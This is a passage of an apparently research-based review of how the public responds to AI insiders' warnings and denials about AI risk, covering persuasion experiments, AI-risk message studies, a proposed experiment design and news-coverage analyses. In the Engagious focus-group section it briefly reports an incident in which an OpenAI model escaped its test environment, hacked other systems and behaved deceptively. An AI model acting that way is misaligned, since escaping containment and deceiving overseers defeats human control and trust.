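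The lawyer persuaded people less when the speech was what they expected, but the reason depended on what they had been told about the lawyer's ties or audience. Participants thought a lawyer with environmentalist ties was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. They thought a lawyer speaking to environmentalists was insincere and telling the audience what it wanted to hear, which is reporting bias. Listeners could suspect AI insiders of either. A researcher who has spent years studying how AI might escape control could be honest and still overrate the danger, while a company spokesperson could know the danger and play it down.

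Wood then ran a follow-up with 288 female students, who read two interviews with a student called Jim. In one, Jim strongly supported or opposed unlimited freedom of speech. In the other, three weeks later, he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side the reader opposed. A control group did not learn his views on free speech. When his two positions clashed, readers found him less consistent but also less biased, and no less sincere. They were also more likely to think factual evidence had shaped his view.

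The effect on the students' own opinions was weak, and neither the expected nor the surprising position changed them reliably more than the control version did. Wood writes in her results section that the expected position changed opinions more, but in her discussion that the surprising one did. The version in the discussion fits her other results better, because students who thought Jim unbiased changed their opinions more.

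Students who read the surprising position also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments than the control group did. Wood suggests that they took his apparent lack of bias as a reason to agree, without weighing his arguments closely. A listener impressed that the head of an AI company wants restraint might likewise pay less attention to the evidence for danger. But few of Wood's students thought the topic was important, and in an earlier experiment on topics closer to students' lives, people remembered more when the speaker surprised them.

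Later experiments mostly support the idea that arguing against one's interest helps. In three studies, participants had more trust in a politician who praised an opponent than in one who attacked the opponent or praised themselves, and they were more willing to consider voting for that politician. In another experiment, reluctant sources, who testified against their own interests, persuaded people more than biased sources did, but no more than objective ones. Speaking against one's interest may therefore only restore the credibility a speaker loses by having a stake. If so, people would believe Amodei at most as readily as they would a neutral expert.

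### Warning about a danger while adding to it

The closest well-studied parallel to an executive who warns about AI while building it is a climate scientist who tells people to save energy but uses a lot of it at home. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) found in two large online surveys that a high carbon footprint greatly reduced such a scientist's credibility, even among people who thought climate change was important. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), they tested whether it also reduced support for the policies the scientist recommended.

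In one experiment, 3,646 Americans read about a leading climate researcher who gives a talk, advises the audience to fly less and save energy, and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. When an audience member asks about his own home, he describes either a modest, efficient house or a large one with a high energy bill. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, he averaged 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one. Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the policies. The drop for renewable energy, the most popular policy, was small enough to be due to chance.

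Part of the fall in credibility comes from how the researchers measured it. Two of the six statements on the credibility scale were about the researcher's behaviour, and one of these was about whether it was consistent with his advice. Participants who had just read about the large house would naturally disagree with that statement, whatever they thought of his science. Moving from full agreement to full disagreement on it would by itself lower the score by 0.33. Attari and colleagues suggest that credibility is probably the main influence on policy support. Among people who found the researcher least credible, 26 of 34 opposed a carbon tax, while 69 of the 81 who found him most credible supported it. But participants answered the policy question first, and those who disliked the tax may have given the researcher lower credibility ratings for recommending it.

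If people react to AI executives in the same way, building the technology they warn about will reduce trust in the executives much more than it reduces backing for the policies they support. The columnist Karpf, for example, accepted Amodei's warning but distrusted Amodei.

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested whether inconsistency hurts experts more than ordinary people. They analysed the answers of 2,204 people who read about a woman recommending a renewable electricity plan. She was either a leading scientist or a neighbour, and she described one of three lifestyles. The credibility scale again ran from −1 to +1, and the scale for interest in the plan ran from 1 to 5.

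| Her lifestyle | Credibility as scientist | Credibility as neighbour | Interest after hearing scientist | Interest after hearing neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

An unsustainable lifestyle hurt the scientist more than the neighbour on both measures. Neither was more persuasive with a very strict lifestyle than with a moderate one, perhaps because people resent those who make them feel guilty. By analogy, an AI company that visibly delayed one risky release might gain about as much credibility for its warnings as one that gave up advanced AI altogether, though these experiments did not involve choices on that scale.

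Sparkman and Attari discuss two ways a speaker's inconsistency could weaken a message. Listeners may dislike hypocrites for claiming values they do not hold, and so trust them less. They may also infer that a danger is not urgent if the person who knows most about it does nothing, much as people ignore smoke in a room when others stay calm. If so, an executive who warns of extinction and then goes back to work could make people less worried about AI.

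Amodei's inconsistency may look worse than a climate scientist's, because Anthropic's models are part of the danger he describes, while one scientist's electricity use has almost no effect on global warming. But he also gives a reason for it, arguing that other companies would build the same systems anyway. Attari and colleagues chose to study home energy partly because they were concerned that participants would excuse a researcher's flights as part of the job, and listeners who accept Amodei's argument may excuse his work in the same way.

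### Changing course

Speakers who lose credibility by ignoring their own advice can regain it by changing their behaviour. In a second experiment, Attari and colleagues told 1,772 people about a climate researcher who either still flew often or wasted energy at home, or had cut back partly or completely. Researchers who had cut back were about as credible as those in the 2016 study whose footprints had always been low, and cutting back partly worked roughly as well as cutting back completely.

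This is encouraging for a company that warns about AI and then slows down, but less so for one that only changes what it says. The researcher kept giving the same advice and changed his behaviour to match it. Amodei's message changed between January and September 2026, and listeners would have to see what Anthropic did next before comparing him with the reformed scientist. Jim, the student in Wood's experiment, is a closer parallel to a speaker whose statements do not fit together, and readers did not think him less sincere for it. But his statements were about two different subjects, while Altman gave conflicting answers to one question, whether AGI had arrived. Listeners may be less forgiving of that.

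### Disclosed interests and reassuring messages

Some philosophers of science recommend that scientists state their values openly so that audiences can take them into account. Elliott and colleagues tested the effects of doing so. Participants saw a slide from a talk by "Dr. Riley Spence" about BPA, a chemical in plastics that some scientists suspect of harming health. In one experiment Spence concluded either that BPA was harmful or that it was not, and in the other he called for either stronger or weaker regulation. Depending on the version, he said that his top priority was economic growth, said that it was public health, or mentioned no values.

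Spence's conclusion affected trust more than his declared values did. On a seven-point scale, people trusted him 1.3 points more when he found harm than when he found none, and 1.5 points more when he wanted stronger regulation than when he wanted less. Declaring a preference for economic growth lowered trust in him by about one point in each experiment. Declaring a preference for public health lowered it by about half a point in the first experiment and had no reliable effect in the second. No group trusted him reliably more for being open about his values.

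Spence's score fell most when he put economic growth first and also reassured people. Among participants who put public health first, declaring his preference for growth lowered his score by 1.6 points when he said BPA was safe and by 2.0 when he wanted less regulation. Huang, a chip maker who reassures the public, is in a similar position with a more obvious stake, so he might have trouble persuading people who are already worried about AI, even if his arguments are good.

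When Spence said he put growth first but reported finding harm, participants who shared his preference trusted him as much as if he had declared no values. Those who put public health first still trusted him less than if he had declared none. Reaching a conclusion that went against his declared values prevented a loss of trust among some participants but did not increase trust in either group.

Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that people also trust researchers less when they disclose industry funding, which is a financial interest rather than a value. Requiring AI insiders to state their shareholdings before speaking about risk could therefore reduce trust in honest speakers as well as dishonest ones, though it would still give the public useful information.

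These results may depend on what people believe beforehand. Participants had just read that scientists suspected BPA was dangerous, and most participants put public health ahead of growth. The samples were also younger and more liberal than the US population. Listeners who think of AI as an ordinary product might trust a reassuring speaker more than these participants did.

A distrusted reassurance may also become more persuasive with time. Hovland and Weiss found that people later stopped connecting what they had read with its source, and came to accept material they had first discounted. A viewer who dismisses Huang's "0% chance" as sales talk might remember the number weeks later but forget who said it. The same could happen to a warning that people first took for marketing. Most experiments in this field ask for opinions within minutes, so they would miss these delayed changes.

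### The employee who resigns

An employee who resigns over safety gives up a salary and stops contributing to the danger, which should make them more credible than an executive who gives the same warning and stays. A company spokesperson who denies the complaint says what the job requires, so listeners should suspect reporting bias. By this reasoning, OpenAI's 2024 reply that it was proud of its safety record should have carried little weight against the employees who signed the open letter.

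But the employee's old job also affects what listeners expect. People may expect someone like Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI, to put safety first. They could think him sincere and still suspect knowledge bias. A head of sales who resigned for the same reason would be more surprising, and so perhaps more persuasive.

Scientists who join protests are a rough parallel to people who resign from AI companies, since both do more than speak. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* describes an experiment in which people read about a scientist who either took part in protests against oil and gas drilling or only endorsed them. Taking part did not make the scientist less credible than only endorsing the protests did, but neither form of activism did much to raise support for climate policies. The experiment did not include a scientist who stayed out of activism,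 so it cannot show whether activism itself reduces credibility. Surveys before and after the 2017 March for Science rallies suggest that reactions depend on the audience's politics, since liberals' attitudes towards scientists improved while conservatives' worsened. Resignations from AI companies could divide people in the same way.

Whistleblowers, unlike protesters, claim to know something the public does not. A better test would attribute the same safety complaint to a current employee, a former employee or an outside critic, and then show some participants the company's denial. If giving up a job adds credibility, the former employee should keep more support than the others after the denial.

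### A costly warning or an advertisement

By Bayesian reasoning, an executive's warning should be more persuasive to people who expect executives to praise their products than to people who think fear sells AI. Those expectations can change. Few people in 2023 would have expected the heads of AI companies to sign a statement about extinction, but by September 2026 the public had heard such warnings for more than three years. Another general warning from Amodei would hardly surprise anyone who had followed the news, though a specific request that would delay his own products might.

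Researchers could measure these expectations before testing the warning. Wood, for example, had a separate group of 79 students rate how likely Jim was to take each position. In a similar experiment on AI, researchers could tell some participants that a slowdown would delay Anthropic's products and others that Anthropic was ahead and had less to lose than its rivals. If both groups read the same passage from Amodei's essay, any difference in their estimates of the danger would show how much his apparent motive matters. Polls that ask whether warnings are marketing give weaker evidence, because people who have already rejected a warning may call it marketing to explain why.

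## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Insiders disagree about how their warnings affect the public. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders in April 2026 to tone down their rhetoric, according to Angelo's *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (2026). In August Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from him or other leaders were the main cause. He called it "a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades (quoted in Willison, 2026).

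Experiments can test these claims about cause and effect. Researchers have shown AI messages to thousands of people, but usually one message at a time and without a named speaker. No published experiment appears to have compared the effects of the same warning from company heads, academics, former employees and officials, or to have shown people two AI insiders who contradict each other. The existing studies measure how much a warning on its own can influence people, and their flaws can guide the design of the missing experiment.

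### What a warning changes

Critics such as Hanna and Bender argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

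People who read about AI causing human extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third (6 to 7% of the scale's length). Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had more participants.

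This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But participants rated each danger separately, and a person can rate every danger highly. The test does not show what happens when dangers compete for front-page space or a parliament's time, which is what many critics have in mind.

All the groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, but they rated the two as about equally serious if they happened. That is hard to understand if they were picturing the end of humanity. Many people may take "existential risk" to mean something bad and distant.

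Longer texts may have larger effects. In May 2024 researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans, some of whom first read a mock news article of just over 400 words on how AI would either improve or damage jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80, twice as much as the positive article raised them. It also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the positive article did not reduce it. An earlier experiment used only one positive or negative sentence, with pictures. Among people who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence.

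The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so this rule removed nobody from it. The people left in the article groups were probably more patient than the control group, which could explain some of the measured effect.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans before and after they read a packet of articles. Most of the packets explained AI neutrally, in versions that did or did not describe it in human terms, and this difference in wording had little or no effect. A fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained unedited extracts from articles on catastrophic risk. Afterwards, the 97 people who read it had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence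 with Bayes factors, which work like the likelihood ratios used earlier to weigh an insider's warning. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views of AI's social effect had changed than if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, the Bayes factor was 37.

Hou and colleagues could not tell whether readers had become more likely to agree that humans might lose control of AI, the belief closest to the packet's subject. To avoid repetition, they measured it with different statements before and after reading, but this makes a small change harder to detect. Still, a frightening text may make people more negative about AI in general without making them believe its main claim.

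At the Harvard event, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose six points. The survey offered seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares report the midpoint of the range containing the median, so a move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range appears as a 20-point rise.

The changes at Harvard depended heavily on what people already knew. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among those who had known a little, 10 among those who had known a moderate amount, and 3 among those who had known a great deal. They fell by an average of 4 among the ten self-described experts. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the differences arose during the event. Confidence also rose most among people who had known only a little, even though they had just heard counterarguments. Perhaps hearing a speaker answer objections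 reassures people more than hearing two speakers contradict each other.

### Why some people reject the warning

A warning cannot change people's minds if they find it irrelevant or implausible. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and why. They then sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed.

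| Reason given | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people in the first row objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and some said they did see AI as a problem, so rejecting the statement is weak evidence that a person is unconcerned. Moss and Sleegers do not list distrust of the signatories among the reasons for disagreeing. The survey dates from 2023, before listeners had heard years of argument about insiders' motives, and people are not always aware of why they disagree. But it suggests that many people dismissed the warning because of its content and did not need an insider to contradict it.

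Insiders' disagreement about dates could most easily affect people who gave "not yet" answers. Someone who thinks the danger is decades off might expect it sooner after hearing Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months for a damaging swarm of AI agents, then return to their earlier view after hearing from a researcher who expects AGI in 2050.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages on six themes. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

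That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Forced choices rank messages against one another, so one message must come last even if all 18 are persuasive. Nobody measured whether people's beliefs changed. The ranking is evidence about which message a campaign should put on a petition, and it is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms. It doesn't show that extinction warnings have no effect on people, and Hoes and Gilardi found that they do have an effect.

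The way a danger is described also affects how people respond to it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Every version increased concern, but stories about a single victim increased it more than statistics about the scale of the problem. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about extinction raised perceived risk more than a hopeful one, but the hopeful one increased support for regulation more, partly because it made regulation seem likely to work.

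These results fit the idea that people judge risks partly by feeling. They also suggest how conflict between insiders could reduce support for regulation without reducing fear. People who hear experts disagree about what to do may stay frightened but conclude that no policy would help.

### Numbers that pull estimates down

An insider's P(doom) can reassure people whose own estimate is higher. In 2024, a small team tested eleven arguments about AI risk on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points.

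The argument from expert opinion did worst. Its readers learned, in effect, that experts put the risk at around 5%. Participants' initial estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so more than half of them started out more worried than the experts. This is a plausible explanation for the poor result, though only about 45 people saw each argument, too few to be sure of the ranking.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have seen, even if that number is uninformative. The experts' 5% is informative, so a person who moves towards it may be learning from it rather than anchoring. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to show some participants a number that those participants knew was arbitrary.

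Either process can move a poll's median and average in opposite directions. If everyone in that survey heard Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% and moved halfway to its midpoint, 15%, the median would rise from 11% to 13%, while the average would fall from 24% to 19.5%. A journalist could truthfully report that Hinton had made the typical person more worried, or that he had made the public less worried on average. If people moved halfway to 5% instead, both figures would fall. An insider who cites the median researcher's 5% to show that the danger is serious may therefore make much of the audience less worried.

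The answer format shifted estimates too. People who chose from buttons gave substantially lower probabilities than people who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem normal.

The first round of the same survey, with only 40 people, came closest to showing both sides, because it listed counterarguments beneath each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and twelve did not change it, though several of those who lowered it said they had found the argument compelling. When the team removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. This pattern matches the Bayesian model's prediction and does not support the alarm hypothesis. But the survey did not attribute either side's arguments to a speaker, so participants could not wonder who was lying or whether anyone was in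 charge.

### Who delivers the message

The best randomised test of whether the messenger matters concerns AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave each of 2,142 Americans a text saying that AI saves energy, a text saying that it uses huge amounts, or no text. They attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100, and those given no text averaged 8.5.

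| Message | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a journalist gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the messages affected people's answers far more than the messenger did. Among the many other outcomes, including support for regulation and subsidies, the messenger clearly affected only people's taste for AI-enabled fridges. The negative text also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. People who read any text, positive or negative, rated themselves as less well informed than the control group did, by about four or five points out of a hundred. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that readers had not previously tried to reconcile AI's energy use with the energy it might save. If so, hearing one insider could make people more aware of how little they know,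 even before another insider contradicts the first.

Who warns about AI may still matter. Neither the scientist nor the journalist had an obvious stake in the answer, and in the experiments on interested speakers, the effects were largest when the speaker had something to gain. A test that compared Huang with a university researcher would vary the speaker's stake, which Brodeur and colleagues held nearly constant.

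The only direct evidence on AI leaders as messengers is much weaker. Engagious, a US research firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to register their reactions to a script arguing for safety rules. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

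For August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says participants no longer saw the catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

This pattern looks like political filtering in July, followed by evidence in August that overcame it. But Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the scripts, and it changed other things between the rounds. The August script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The firm was also trying to build a persuasive case for safety rules, so it had reason to look for a script that worked. The finding most relevant to insiders' disagreements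 may be that first-round participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a dispute about extinction might not reduce support for those policies.

Only one set of experiments has tested a claim that AI scientists agree, and the claim was about AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by raising people's estimates of scientific agreement. Research on climate change has found a similar chain of small effects.

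### Whether the changes are real and lasting

Participants in an experiment often guess what the researchers want and supply it, which psychologists call a demand effect. In the 2024 survey of arguments, one of the eleven "arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity" said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. Ratings of how convincing a message is, which campaigners often rely on, may therefore measure politeness as much as persuasion. Changes in participants' probability estimates were a better guide, as the music argument ranked third from the bottom in raising those estimates. Even so, one participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

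Asking people the same question before and after a message is the design most likely to bias their answers, because asking twice hints that the answer should change. The Harvard survey and the 2024 study of arguments both did this. Hoes and Gilardi compared separate groups, which is safer, but someone who has just read five headlines about extinction can still guess the subject of the study.

None of these studies reports asking the same people again weeks later, so they measured only immediate effects. A person who raises their P(doom) after an evening talk at Harvard may forget the number within a week, or may spend the next month reading about AI and raise it further. The studies also don't test repeated messages, although the public has heard insiders' warnings many times since 2023. Hou and colleagues make this point about their own null result on wording, which leaves open whether small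 effects build up over time.

Many of the participants were also regular survey-takers. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, an online platform where people answer questionnaires for pay, as did Hou and colleagues. Hou and colleagues then dropped the 85 people who failed a reading test, so their results come from careful readers.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on conflicting statements from insiders needs at least the four groups described earlier, which read a warning, a denial, both or neither. The group that reads neither should get an article of the same length on another subject, so that the groups do not differ in patience, as they may have in the 2024 experiment with mock news articles. Half of those who read both statements should see the warning first.

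Researchers would have to choose between real and invented speakers. If they invented speakers, they could attribute identical words to a company head, a professor and an employee who has resigned, but the results would not reflect what the public already thinks of Altman or Huang. With real speakers, they could not change the words without misleading participants. As a compromise, they could use real quotations and vary only which true facts accompany them, such as what Anthropic stands to lose or gain from a slowdown. They could also use Altman's real statements to test the effect of self-contradiction, because he signed the extinction statement in 2023 and complained in 2026 that the industry had focused too much on risks.

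Researchers should either leave probabilities out of the statements or vary them randomly, so that they don't mistake anchoring for persuasion. About a week beforehand, participants should type their own P(doom), rather than choose a range, in a survey that also covers other subjects. After reading the statements, they should answer again, rate each speaker's competence and honesty separately, and say whether they think any policy could reduce the danger. To estimate demand effects, the researchers could tell a random subset of participants that they expect the article to reduce concern. If that subset answers much like the rest, the desire to please the researchers probably explains little of the change in participants' answers.

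The reactions that conflicting statements might cause would then leave different traces.

| Reaction | Average P(doom) among people who read both | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Higher than the two separate effects predict | Worry rises as well |
| Cancelling out | About the same as among people who read neither | Trust in the speakers changes little |
| Distrust | Could be anything | Both speakers lose more trust than when people read only one of them |
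| Political filtering | Little change overall | Liberals and conservatives move apart |
| Fatalism | Little change | Fewer people think any policy would help |

The experiment would have to be large because the estimated effect of the contradiction combines four group averages, each with its own random error. Suppose people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for answers with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. With n people in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect is 2 × 25/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a contradiction effect of four points, researchers need a standard error of about 1.43, which takes 1,225 people per group, or 4,900 in all. Detecting a four-point difference between two groups takes only about 610 people in each. If the contradiction effect is two points, the total rises to 19,600.

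A first experiment on conflicting insider statements is affordable, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment alone. Comparing Democrats with Republicans, or several kinds of speaker, would require many more participants. Researchers should also interview everyone again after two or three weeks, and expect some to drop out.

Even this design would require participants to read the statements. Most of the Engagious participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before their focus group, although the firm found it alarming enough to build a script around it. Another group could see a page of twenty ordinary headlines, including the warning and the denial, and open whichever they liked. The share who opened both would give a rough estimate of how many people encounter a contradiction on their own.

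## Studies of news coverage and online discussion

Whether people hear both a warning and a denial from AI insiders depends first on what the news media publish. The European Commission's research service, JRC (2025), counted 293,729 articles on generative AI in Europe's mainstream online media between January 2022 and July 2025, or about 6,800 a month. Researchers usually study the content of such articles by sampling them.

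### How a content analysis works

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied how The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal covered AI between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They analyzed the 208 articles that raised the subject in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated the article and whom it cited. The students also coded some of the same articles separately to measure how often they agreed.

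Percentage agreement is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 articles mentions human extinction. Each says yes to ten articles, and they agree on 90 of the 100, but they both said yes to only five of the 15 articles that at least one of them picked. Two people who each picked ten articles at random would agree on about 82. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure Vicsek and colleagues used, corrects for this by dividing the actual disagreement (10%) by the disagreement expected from chance (18%) and subtracting the result from 1. The coders in the example score about 0.44. Vicsek and colleagues' coders generally scored above 0.80.

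*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) used a measure that corrects for chance differently. It assumes that guessing coders would choose every category equally often, and it would give the same pair of coders 0.80. The study's eleven coders scored 0.70 on how a passage interpreted AI and 0.72 on who was speaking. These scores are not directly comparable with Vicsek and colleagues' figures.

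High agreement between people also doesn't guarantee that a computer will apply their rules well. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), two researchers sorted 1,060 descriptions of harms from AI, with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.97. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o sorted the same descriptions, it scored only 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. The team therefore reported results only for the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the relevant cases.

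### Whom reporters quote

In the best-known early study, *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) reports that only 4% of articles in this study, and in a similar German one, cited anyone from civil society.

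Industry still had the largest share of voices from outside journalism a few years later, but by a smaller margin. Zai and colleagues analysed 1,588 articles published in eight newspapers in the US, UK, Germany and Switzerland between November 2020 and November 2022. They recorded each interpretation of AI and who offered it. Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations, business people 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. Business people supplied about 36% of the interpretations that did not come from journalists, and scientists about 31%.

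Zai and colleagues also analyzed the same articles by computer and found that politicians were the largest group of speakers, at 33%. The program counted named people who were the subjects of sentences, whether or not they were offering a view of AI. Counting names by computer could therefore greatly overstate how much the public hears from politicians.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times coverage from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted on AI worked in the commercial technology industry. Reporters tended to call industry sources "AI experts", but they called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" and cast academics and campaigners as sceptics. The study covers one newspaper over three months and comes from an organisation critical of the industry's influence, so it doesn't show that industry's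 share has doubled since 2018.

Counting news sources by employer cannot show how often insiders contradict each other, because it puts Amodei and Huang in the same category. Vicsek and colleagues came closer to measuring this by recording whether the people cited in an article had a stake in the AI product it discussed.

| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
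|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

A quarter of the articles cited only people with something to gain. Some of these were still critical because the journalists added their own doubts, as they did in 38% of such articles in The New York Times and 7% in The Wall Street Journal. Of the 32 articles that cited a former employee, 56% were mainly about costs, compared with 30% of those that cited someone currently in business.

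These figures don't show that sources determine an article's tone, because a reporter who has already decided to write a critical article will look for a former employee to quote, and one covering a product launch will call the company. Either way, readers of an article that quotes only one of them see only one side of the argument between companies and their former staff.

The public also hears far more from some company heads than from others. For *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), the media-analysis firm Carma studied 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27%, Huang 13% and Amodei 4%. Altman's changing statements about AGI therefore had a much better chance of reaching people in 2025 than any disagreement between Amodei and Huang. The figures measure how often articles featured these leaders, and an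 article about Musk may have nothing to do with AI risk.

### Extinction and AGI in the news

Only a few of the 208 pre-ChatGPT articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. Grandiose promises were also rare, and usually took up a sentence or two linked to someone developing the product. Articles more often expressed disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises.

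*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 16,312 news articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The articles came from 27 countries, and each described at least one harm. Coverage of extinction was still fairly small during this period.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
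| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, or roughly 3% of the 42,853 articles on AI that the team collected. The true share could be higher or lower because GPT-4o made mistakes. The team could download only 26% of the articles it identified, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, so its sample probably under-represents the subscription newspapers that report most closely on AI companies.

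This is compatible with the common complaint that the media are obsessed with doom when that complaint is about tone, since an article can be gloomy about AI without mentioning extinction. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, for example, argues that dystopian depictions of AI have far outweighed utopian ones, and cites a British analysis that found headlines in early 2023 were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. Headlines may also be gloomier than the articles beneath them. According to Vicsek and colleagues, most studies of coverage since ChatGPT have analysed only headlines or parts of articles, and these studies disagree about whether the coverage is mainly positive.

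Studies of American newspapers find that extinction is one of several worries about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* lists it with disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms and environmental costs as the main fears in established US media. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's social and economic effects.

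*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news stories about AI across world regions and reports that North American ones stress caution more. Much of the difference disappears after allowing for the generally negative tone of North American news, so AI insiders may not be the reason for it. Some Americans may therefore have grown more pessimistic about AI because of the tone of their news in general, even if they never heard a warning from an insider such as Amodei.

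News about AGI is harder to count because articles can raise expectations of AGI without using the term. In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a companion to the 2018 study, Brennen and colleagues argued that British news built up the idea of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could solve almost any problem. Reporters did this through their choice of sources and comparisons, so no source had to claim that AGI was near.

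Studies of AI news have mostly counted themes and tones rather than forecasts, so they don't show how often readers see conflicting claims about AGI side by side. Researchers could measure this with fairly little work by collecting the news reports of each of Altman's statements about AGI and counting how many mention an earlier one. If few do, most readers saw his changes of position as separate news stories and had no contradiction to react to.

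### Talk on social media

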